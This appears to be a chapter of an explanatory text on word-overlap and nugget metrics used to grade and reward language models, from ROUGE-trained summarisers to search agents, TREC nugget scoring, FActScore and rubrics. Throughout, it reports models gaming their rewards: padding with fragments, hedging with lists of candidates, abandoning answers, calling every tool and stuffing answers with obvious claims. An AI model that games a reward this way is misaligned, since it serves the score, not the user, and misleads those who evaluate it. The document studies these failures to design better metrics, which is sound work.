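Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, wrote this as a quantity to minimise:

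$$L = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t)$$

Here *r* is the reward, *ŷ* is the baseline text, *y<sup>s</sup>* is the sampled text, and *p*(*y<sup>s</sup><sub>t</sub>*) is the probability the model gave to the *t*-th word of the sample. If the sample scores 0.45 and the baseline 0.40, the bracket is −0.05, so reducing *L* makes the sampled words more probable.

Every word in the sample gets the same push, whether it conveyed the content, matched the reference by chance or didn't match at all. Over many samples, useless words should appear about as often in low-scoring answers as in high-scoring ones, so their pushes cancel, while the pushes for a trick that reliably raises the score don't.

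### Summarisers trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of a neural network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first learned by word prediction alone, the second started from the first and trained on a ROUGE-L reward, and the third combined the two objectives. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

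| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and also raised the other two scores, but readability fell by 2.6 points on a 10-point scale. The usual fault was a string of incomplete sentences at the end. One summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries of the same article scored 41.58 and 44.00. It also states that Jenson Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg, although Button never started the race. The other two summaries contain false statements too, so the reward didn't introduce the problem, but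 it didn't discourage it either.

The fragments make sense because they can raise the score. When the score is about 0.4, added text raises it if more than a fifth of the added words make new matches, and a fragment like "The race" can easily do that. The resulting text looks much like the broken text that Mu and Lim built by hand, though in this case nobody designed it.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. This stricter measure may have worked poorly as a reward because ROUGE-2 scores are so low that extra text can raise them even if few of the added word pairs match.

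The results for the combined objective are the best early evidence that an overlap reward can help. Its summaries scored higher than those from word prediction alone on all three versions of ROUGE and on both human ratings. The word-prediction part of the objective makes a sequence like "In. . . And." very improbable, because human summaries don't contain it, so the model has to find its extra matches in fairly normal sentences. However, the gains of about 0.3 on the human ratings are small for a sample of 100 articles, and the paper gives no margin of error.

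*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) also found that a ROUGE-L reward improved every automatic metric on the same news articles. The paper's best model was instead trained on two rewards, a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words and a score for logical consistency. It beat the ROUGE-L model on the automatic metrics, and people preferred it to an earlier published system on relevance and readability. The human comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from matching words, because the model was trained on both rewards.

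### Picking the best of many summaries

A simpler way to optimise a score is to have the model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Writing more answers optimises the score more strongly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to compare ROUGE with a *reward model*, a language model trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They trained their reward models on 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

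For each post, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries. The researchers picked one by ROUGE or by one of three reward models, and people compared it with the summary the post's author had written. The summaries picked by ROUGE peaked in quality with fewer candidates than those picked by the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Their quality also declined much faster as the number of candidates grew further.

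Random error in ROUGE scores wouldn't by itself make quality decline. Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and that score and quality have a correlation of 0.20. Picking the highest scorer from a larger pool then raises the score, and about 4% of that gain reflects better quality. Quality would therefore still rise slightly. If it falls, answers with unusually high overlap must tend to be worse than the rest.

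Stiennon and colleagues also found that ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with human preferences on about 57% of pairs written by models trained on reference summaries, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, of pairs written by a model trained on human preferences. The reward models agreed with human preferences on 62% of the pairs from that model. They were also much better than ROUGE at detecting swapped roles. At least 92.9% of the time, they scored the original summary above a version that changed who did what.

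Reward models have the same weakness in a milder form. As the researchers trained summarisers harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward models also gave longer summaries higher scores. They were expensive because collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, while ROUGE needs only a reference.

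### Rewards for search agents

Researchers returned to overlap rewards in 2025 to train *search agents*, language models that query a search engine, read the results, search again if necessary and then answer. They train the agents by reinforcement learning on the score of the final answer. The reference answers are mostly names, dates and short phrases, so the usual partial-credit reward is word-level F1.

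*Search-R1* (2025) used exact match as its reward, while *ReSearch* (2025) used word-level F1 plus a small reward for correct formatting. *SAAS* (2026), which is designed to stop agents from searching more than they need to, rewards answers by F1 and penalises extra searches only if the answer's F1 is exactly 1.

Each rule creates a different incentive when the model is unsure. The table gives the average reward for each way of answering when the reference is "1911" and the model assigns equal probability to 1909 and 1911.

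| Answer | Exact match | Contains the reference | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, chosen by a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "1909 or 1911" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "1909 1911" | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

A reward that only checks whether an answer contains the reference gives full credit to an answer that lists every possibility. F1 gives a bare list a little credit, and exact match gives it none.

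Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of the three rewards. These are average scores out of 100 over three sets of questions that require combining several facts:

| Reward in training | Exact match | Contains the reference | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.3 | 39.7 | 44.2 |
| Contains the reference | 50.5 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
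| Word-level F1 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 |

The model trained on exact match scored lowest even on exact match. Most of the gap comes from two of the three question sets. On HotpotQA, its exact-match score was 55.0, against 58.0 for the F1-trained model, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it was 29.0 against 55.4. A single bad training run could explain such an uneven result. The rewards also differed in scale, because a wrong answer lost a full point under the two all-or-nothing rules and nothing under F1.

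The exact-match reward produced the shortest responses, counting both reasoning and answer, and F1 produced the longest. The "contains" reward often led to long responses that surrounded the right answer with irrelevant material, as one would expect from the table about 1911.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) chose F1 as the reward in *ZeroSearch* because, in early experiments, an exact-match reward led the model to write excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. A padded answer would score zero under a strict exact-match rule, so their early reward was probably closer to checking whether the answer contained the reference.

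### Why the comparisons disagree

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that F1 was the worse reward. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over seven question sets.

| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Word-level F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
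| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The F1-trained model scored lower than the other model even on F1. Its answers were slightly longer (2.85 against 2.42 on average early in training), but the main problem was that it stopped answering many questions. When its score collapsed, the share of questions it answered fell sharply, while the accuracy of its answers hardly changed. A missing answer earns zero, the same as a wrong one, so leaving a question unanswered did not lower the model's score if it would have got the question wrong. Deducting 0.1 for never searching and 0.1 for never answering fixed this, and the F1-trained model then did better than the other.

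The explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives a missing answer the same score as a wrong one, and the model trained with exact match didn't collapse. The comparison also omits exact match with the same penalties, so part of the final lead may come from the penalties rather than from F1.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison, training a 0.8-billion-parameter model three times with each of three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. Over equal training time, the models rewarded for exact match scored lowest in every repetition, even when measured by exact match. The best run answered 35.2% of questions exactly right, up from 9.2% before training. The F1-trained models never stopped answering, and Jayadas and colleagues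 say the trigger for the collapse is still unknown.

They suggest that a weak model learns little from exact match because it is almost never right. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

*A<sub>i</sub>* sets how strongly training pushes the model towards answer *i*. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With groups of five and a 9.2% chance of each answer being right, all five would be wrong in 0.908<sup>5</sup>, or about 62%, of groups. Even in those groups, F1 gives a near miss a higher score than an answer that is far off. Some of the team's measurements during training fit this explanation and others don't.

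Giving partial credit for near misses has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares F1 with a model judge's verdicts on 1,176 answers and lists many failures. "June 16, 1909" scores 0.67 against a reference of "June 16, 1911", as does "Laurel McGraw Wagner" against "Lauren McGraw Wagner". "Second" scores 0 against "2", and "Trojans" scores 0 against "the Trojan side".

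If one answer in a group of five gives the wrong year and scores 0.67, while the other four score 0, the formula gives the wrong date an *A* of 2.0. A fully correct answer in its place would also get 2.0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. If the group contains both, the correct date gets 1.58 and the wrong one 0.79, so training still pushes the model towards the wrong date, but half as strongly. This may be useful early in training, since an answer with the right day and month probably came from the right page, but later it rewards a mistake.

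Wan and colleagues trained agents on verdicts from a cheap model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, instead of F1, and the agents improved substantially. A larger model from the same family graded the final answers and agreed with Flash-Lite on 97.6% of them, so the test somewhat favoured the agents trained on Flash-Lite's verdicts. The researchers also checked 100 of the larger model's gradings by hand and found strong agreement, though only on questions with short, definite answers.

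Precision matters in a reward even when the units aren't words. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to choose software tools for chemistry questions. When the reward was only recall, the share of the required tools that the model used, the model learned to call every tool. Its F1 for choosing tools was 32.82, compared with 95.38 when the reward included precision.

### Long answers with a ROUGE reward

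Answers of a few words leave little room for the broken text that Paulus and colleagues saw. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested ROUGE-L as a reward for long answers. They trained two small models with GRPO on ELI5 questions and instructions from two other collections, with reference answers averaging 185 words. They compared ROUGE-L with BERTScore, with a general reward model, and with PrefBERT, a small model they had trained to predict human ratings of an answer given its reference.

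GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers then rated the larger model's answers to 150 prompts without knowing which version had written them.

| Reward in training | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B model | GPT-4 rating, 3B model | Human rating, 3B model | Words per answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
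| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated both models lower after they were trained on ROUGE-L. The smaller model's largest drop was on ELI5, where the share of its answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 49% to 6%. Human raters rated the larger model slightly higher after training, but their figures are unreliable. PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three collections it averages, which is impossible.

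The ROUGE-trained model often gave generic answers. Asked to sort some AI technologies into categories, it defined each one instead. Repeats made up 8.6% of its word pairs, up from 4.7% before training. Its answers didn't get longer and, unlike the 2017 summaries, remained readable.

One reason is that the model barely learned to raise the score, with ROUGE-L rising by only about 0.05 during training. Li, Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward gave the model too little information to learn from. GRPO's formula may have made this worse. If four answers to a question score 0.20, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.22, the formula converts these scores to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference that could come from a single function word affects training as much as a real difference in quality would.

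The general reward model was easier to exploit than ROUGE-L. Its reward rose with answer length, and by the sixtieth training step the model being trained was already writing up to the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 gave the resulting 710-word answers the highest average score among the trained models' answers, but the human raters liked them less than the starting model's answers.

The references probably held the models back too. When Li, Chang and colleagues trained the 3B model to predict the reference answers word by word, GPT-4's rating of its answers fell from 3.59 to 2.59, and the human raters also ranked it last. Many ELI5 references are casual Reddit replies, and the starting model already wrote better answers than those. Rewarding such a model for ROUGE pushes it toward worse answers, even when it isn't gaming the metric.

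## Partial credit with larger units

Most of the unearned points in these experiments come from function words, topic words and stock phrases, which don't state facts. A grader can avoid giving these points by crediting facts instead. A good answer to the question about ice should contain two facts, that water expands when it freezes and that ice is less dense than liquid water. Researchers call such facts *nuggets*.

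A person who grades by these nuggets gives full marks to the correct paraphrase about freezing water, which ROUGE-1 ranked last, and no marks to the reversed answer, the vague answer or the answer about cats. But someone has to decide where one fact ends and the next begins, and a person or program has to check whether an answer contains each fact. Either decision can inflate scores again.

### Nuggets in the TREC evaluations

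NIST introduced nugget scoring in 2003 at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups test their systems on the same questions. *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, by Jimmy Lin (not the Lin who created ROUGE) and Demner-Fushman, describes the procedure. For a question such as "What is the Cassini space probe?", a NIST assessor read all the systems' answers, did some research and wrote a list of nuggets. The assessor marked each nugget "vital" if a good answer had to contain it, or "okay" if it was worth including but not essential. The assessor then judged which nuggets each answer contained, by meaning rather than wording.

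If an answer contains *r* of the *R* vital nuggets and *a* okay nuggets, and has *l* characters without spaces, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{r}{R} \qquad \text{allowance} = 100\,(r+a) \qquad \text{precision} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{allowance}}{l}\right)$$

True precision would require a count of every fact in the answer, which assessors in a pilot study could not produce. The formula uses length instead, allowing 100 characters for each nugget found. Okay nuggets add nothing to recall, but they let an answer run longer without a penalty. The final score is the *F*<sub>β</sub> that Lin used for ROUGE-L, with β set to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in the next two years, so recall counts far more than precision.

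The answer key for Cassini has eight vital and eight okay nuggets. One system's answer included two newspaper sentences. The first mentions the probe's 32 kilograms of plutonium and its seven-year journey, both vital. The second says that Cassini will send a probe named Huygens into the atmosphere of Titan (vital) and drop instruments by parachute to look for oceans of ethane (two okay nuggets). If these sentences were the whole answer, recall would be 3/8, or 0.375. Their 402 characters are within the allowance of 500, so precision is 1 and

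$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times 1 \times 0.375}{9 \times 1 + 0.375} = 0.40$$

If the system pads the answer to 1,000 characters by adding about 120 words that contain no nugget, precision drops to 0.5 but the score drops only to 0.385. If the added words contained one more vital nugget, the score would be 0.508. Padding therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 12% chance of including another vital nugget. Padding helps less easily than under ROUGE, since function words no longer raise the score, but there is still an incentive to write more. A false statement lowers the score only by making the answer longer.

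### Matching nuggets by their words

Researchers who wanted to test a change to their system had to wait for the next year's TREC or grade the answers themselves. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) introduced POURPRE, a program that automates the grading. For each nugget in the human-written key, POURPRE computes the share of the nugget's words that occur in each passage of the answer, and the highest share is the nugget's score. If a nugget consists of the words A, B, C and D, and the best-matching passage contains B, C and D, the nugget scores 0.75. Recall is the average score of the vital nuggets.

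With the two ice nuggets worded as "water expands when it freezes" and "ice is less dense than water", this word matching gives the following recall:

| Answer | Person checking meaning | POURPRE |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (correct) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Reversed (wrong) | 0 | 0.82 |
| Vague (explains nothing) | 0 | 0.57 |
| Why cats purr | 0 | 0.28 |

POURPRE's answer key lists facts, but the program still gives credit for words, so it repeats all the old errors. Its first version also allowed 100 characters for any nugget with a score above zero. The cat answer contains "when", "it" and "is", so it gets an allowance of 200 characters, and its 73 characters get perfect precision.

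POURPRE nevertheless ranked whole systems well. The Kendall's tau between its rankings and the official ones was 0.89 in 2003 (with β at 3), 0.83 in 2004 and 0.71 in 2005. ROUGE-1 recall, computed against all the nuggets joined together, with function words removed, reached 0.82, 0.79 and 0.67 in the same years. When Lin and Demner-Fushman corrected the shorthand and typing errors in the 2005 key, ROUGE-1 rose to 0.76, while POURPRE stayed at 0.71.

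They also tried ROUGE's matching inside the nugget formula, and the results hardly changed. They concluded that POURPRE's advantage came from how the formula treats vital nuggets and length, and that how words were matched mattered little.

In 2005, the assessors judged a trained librarian's answers the best, but POURPRE scored them poorly. The librarian had taken part to show how well a person could do. Nearly all the systems copied sentences from documents, while the librarian summarised the documents. As in ELI5, the ranking worked among systems that copied text but failed for an answer in someone's own words.

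### Content units for summaries

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method for evaluating summaries in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They split reference summaries into Atomic Content Units, short statements that each carry one fact and the minimum context needed to understand it. The researchers wrote the units, and crowdworkers checked whether a system's summary contained each one. The score is the share of units present, so it measures recall.

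Breaking the judgment into yes-or-no questions made people more consistent. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa, compared with averages of 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections.

Because the score is a recall, longer summaries still have an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by a penalty for any summary *s* that is longer than its reference *r*:

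$$\text{penalty} = \exp\left(\min\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

The length penalty's parameter α was chosen so that the adjusted scores no longer correlated with length. On news articles, the systems GSum and CTRLSum had almost the same unadjusted score (44.5 and 44.6), but GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and CTRLSum's 71. The reference summaries averaged 55. After the penalty, GSum scored 34.9 and CTRLSum 36.1.

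People who graded without a reference also had a length bias. Their ratings mostly followed a general taste that favoured longer summaries regardless of the article, and had almost no correlation with ratings that compared each summary with a reference.

### Nuggets written and checked by a language model

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 for its track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a collection of web passages and write a cited answer of up to 400 words. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had GPT-4o do the assessor's work:

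1. The model reads the relevant passages ten at a time and updates a list of at most 30 nuggets, each of one to twelve words.
2. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20.
3. It reads an answer and labels each nugget "support", "partial support" or "not support".
4. A program computes the score. The official score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. An alternative version also gives half marks for partial support.

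Pradeep and colleagues print two sets of nugget labels for an answer to a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. One set comes from GPT-4o alone, and the other from a NIST assessor who had edited GPT-4o's draft list of nuggets. The assessor's list has six vital nuggets. The assessor labeled one as fully supported and none as partially supported, so the answer scores 0.17 with or without half marks. GPT-4o's own list has nine vital nuggets, three of which it labeled as partially supported. Its official score for the answer is at least twice the assessor's, and half marks would add another 0.17.

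Some of GPT-4o's partial labels give credit to answers that come close to a nugget without stating it. GPT-4o gave partial support to the nugget that the rulers' involvement increased because of European demand, though the answer says only that European traders relied on them. In another case, it was too strict, giving only partial support to "exchanged slaves for firearms" although the answer mentions guns among the goods the rulers received and the assessor gave full support to a nearly identical nugget.

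Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, counted the labels on a larger scale. On 36 questions with identical nuggets, assessors gave full support to 35.6% of nuggets and partial support to 6.6%. GPT-4o gave full support to 27.2% and partial support to 18.7%. Half marks would add about three percentage points to the average score with the assessors' labels and about nine with GPT-4o's. This would bring GPT-4o's average to 36.6%, close to the assessors' 35.6% for full support alone. The extra credit offsets GPT-4o's strictness in the average but does not correct its individual labels.

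The next year, the model was lenient instead of strict. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report results for 22 long, many-sided questions. Assessors edited the nuggets, and then both the assessors and GPT-4.1 checked 20 sets of answers against them. The model gave all 20 sets higher official scores than the assessors did, averaging about 0.34 against 0.25. A fixed correction for the model's leniency would have been wrong in one of the two years.

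The rankings were more stable. In 2024, the fully automatic scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with scores for which assessors edited the nuggets and checked the answers, and 0.73 with scores for which assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch. The second comparison covered only 20 questions, which partly explains the lower figure. Within a single question, the average tau in the first comparison was only 0.49, or 0.66 when people had edited the nuggets and the model only checked the answers. Pradeep and colleagues concluded that the automatic method is not adequate for finding out what went wrong in individual answers. ROUGE also agreed better with human grading when scores were averaged over many questions.

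Splitting a fact can also increase an answer's score. GPT-4o had listed "African rulers sold war captives, criminals, and debtors" as one nugget, and the assessor split it into three. If the key had three other nuggets, an answer that contained only this statement would score 1/4 before the split and 3/6 after. The assessor also downgraded the three new nuggets to "okay", so they did not affect the official score.

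A separate TREC check measures whether each sentence is supported by the passage it cites, and vague sentences do well on it. One question in 2025 was about sport's effect on society, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side". A sentence describing this effect as "multi-faceted, encompassing" those same four topics was graded as fully supported. A more informative sentence, which said that events like Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonate although inequality remains, was graded as only partially supported. Copying the question had also earned points under ROUGE-L.

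Longer answers also tended to score higher in 2024, though scores varied widely among answers of equal length. One remedy is to count a nugget only if the answer also cites a document that contains it, as *Beyond Relevance* (2026) does. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Insider Knowledge* that nugget scores can become nearly perfect if the answer key leaks or a system can predict it, so organisers need to keep the key secret.

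### Credit for answers that the reference implies

Another way to give partial credit is to check which answer logically implies the other. *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (Yao and Barbosa, 2024) illustrates this with the question of where the television show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed. The reference answer is "Oak Island", and exact match gives no credit to either of two other answers. "Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia" implies the reference and adds detail, while "Nova Scotia, Canada" follows from the reference but is less specific.

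The method first uses GPT-3.5 to turn the question and each answer into a statement, such as "The TV show The Curse of Oak Island is filmed on Oak Island". The model then tests whether the candidate's statement implies the reference's, and vice versa. The candidate counts as correct if either implication holds and wrong if neither does. For a less specific answer, the model writes out the steps needed to get from the reference to the candidate. The partial marks depend on the number of steps or on the model's rating of how hard they are.

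On GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions, the method matched human verdicts 90.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for checking whether the answer contained the reference and 96.6% for a second person. Among less specific answers, the partial marks separated the ones people accepted from the ones they rejected with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for word-level F1.

Logical implication has loopholes too, because a true statement implies many weaker ones. "Oak Island" implies "somewhere in Canada" and also "somewhere on Earth". The reference "Ice floats because water expands when it freezes" implies the vague answer that ice floats because of what happens to water when it freezes. It also implies the answer that gives expansion *or* trapped air as the cause. An answer that gives expansion *and* trapped air as causes implies the reference, so the definition counts it as an improvement on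 the reference, although half of it is false.

GPT-3.5 may not have applied the definition so literally, and counting steps should lower the marks for very vague answers. Yao and Barbosa tested the method on short factual answers and say it's unclear how well it would work on longer ones.

### Counting true claims

Nugget scores measure how much of the expected content an answer contains. To measure how much of an answer is true, a program can split it into short claims, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and report the share it can confirm, called *factual precision*. The best-known version, FActScore (2023), uses a language model to split the answer and was first applied to biographies.

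Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that obvious or repeated claims can easily raise this score. They trained two models to write biographies full of statements that were almost certain to be true, or to repeat the same safe facts in different words. One of the models was GPT-2, a 2019 model that contains little information about most people. Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before the program checks them.

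| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty biographies score 28 points higher than Mistral's real ones. In a second experiment, the researchers made about half of the correct claims in ordinary biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

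CORE removes a claim if another selected claim implies it. It weights each claim by −log *p*, where *p* is the claim's probability given only what is true of nearly everyone, such as that the subject is a person. Less likely claims therefore get more weight. A claim with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. In the second experiment, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals once CORE had filtered their claims.

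The filter also deals with split facts. Suppose a biography says that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1968, though the mission flew in 1969. A program might split this into four claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1968, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. Three of the four are true, so the statement loses only a quarter of the marks for the wrong date. CORE would keep only the most informative claim, which is false, and the statement would score zero. This prevents the inflation, but it brings back all-or-nothing grading for each statement, so a wrong year loses as many marks as a wrong profession.

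The filter sometimes also lowers the scores of honest answers. On medical questions, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues also warn that CORE can't stop every form of gaming and depends on how well another model judges whether one claim implies another.

Factual precision also has the opposite problem to recall, because an answer with one true claim gets 100%. Two later scores, SAFE and VeriScore, address this by setting a target number of facts, *K*. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains that an answer reaches full recall once it has *K* supported facts. Here is the effect with *K* = 20, using F1 to combine precision and recall:

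| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, true | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 claims, 10 true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 20 obvious true claims | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The target stops very short answers from getting high scores, and facts beyond the twentieth no longer raise recall. But it gives a new reason to add obvious claims to an answer that is still short of the target, so it should be used with a filter like CORE's. *All Claims Are Equal* proposes scores that take each claim's importance into account, much as TREC assessors did when they marked some nuggets as vital.

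A set of true claims can also form a false account. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that mixes the lives of a swimmer and an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim on its own, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, even though no real person fits the whole description.

Researchers can test such a score before relying on it with text that adds no information. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) adds phrases such as "The summary entails information in the document" to summaries and measures how the score changes.

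### Rubrics with points

A *rubric* is a list of grading criteria, which can cover more than facts. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a model judge decides whether the answer meets it. An answer gets all of a criterion's points or none. The score is the sum of these points divided by the total of the positive points available.

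A rubric for the question about ice might give 6 points for explaining that water expands when it freezes and 4 for saying that this makes ice less dense. It might deduct 6 for saying that water shrinks and 4 for giving any other false cause.

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 6 + 4 | 1.0 |
| Reversed | −6 | −0.6 |
| Expansion only | 6 | 0.6 |
| Air bubbles only | −4 | −0.4 |
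| Expansion or air bubbles | 6 − 4 | 0.2 |

Negative points lower the score for a false statement, which neither recall nor a length allowance could do, but they still leave some reward for hedging. A writer who can't decide between expansion and air bubbles and picks one by tossing a coin averages 0.1, while one who offers both gets 0.2. Hedging lowers the score only when the penalty for the wrong cause is larger than the credit for the right one, and then a writer who doesn't know the cause does best to give none.

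General rubrics apply the same criteria to every question. In February 2026, Jahan and colleagues scored long answers on nine of them: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. Language models produced several of the scores, and VeriScore produced the factuality score. They then fitted a formula that uses the differences between two answers' scores to predict which answer people prefer. The formula was right on 68.3% of test pairs. GPT-4o, asked directly, was right on 69.4%, and on 69.8% when also given definitions of the nine criteria.

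Coherence had the largest weight in the formula (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. This doesn't mean accuracy is unimportant, because about 70% of the pairs in the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where preferences are inferred from votes and voters often can't check the facts. The experts in the 2023 study could check them, and they mentioned accuracy more than anything else. The researchers suggest that relevance had a negative weight (−0.31) because wordy answers can score well on it without being preferred.

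When the judges erred, they tended to favour the longer answer. GPT-4o picked it in 59% of the 419 test pairs on which it disagreed with people, compared with 54% for Llama 4. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about a tenth when the researchers altered characters in important words, although the meaning was still clear, and by less than 3% when they replaced words with synonyms.

The judges also sometimes gave circular preferences among three answers to the same question, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. GPT-4o did this in 4.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. Word overlap can't produce such a cycle because it gives each answer one fixed score.

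### Jobs that a cheap overlap score can still do

Fixed, repeatable scores are useful when the wording itself matters, as in a *regression check*, which looks for unintended changes after a software update. The maintainers of a question-answering system can save its answers to a few hundred questions, ask the same questions after the update, and compare each new answer with the old one. The old answers are the references, so changes in wording are what the check should find. The system must normally give the same answer twice, so random word choice has to be switched off.

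ROUGE-2 suits this check better than ROUGE-1, which stays at 1 when two names are swapped. The maintainers should reread every answer that scores below 1 rather than set a lower cut-off, because one wrong word barely lowers the score of a long answer. The check finds the answers that changed, but a person or a model judge still has to decide whether they got worse.

Shared word pairs can also help find copied text. In Krishna and colleagues' data, answers shared on average less than a tenth of their word pairs with Wikipedia paragraphs, even those retrieved for the question. An answer of normal length that shares half of its word pairs with a single web page was probably copied from it, unless the answer is mostly a quotation or a list of names. A copy detector based on word pairs would correctly flag the reversed ice answer, which is the reference with two words changed. It would miss the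 paraphrase, even if the writer had taken the whole explanation from the reference.
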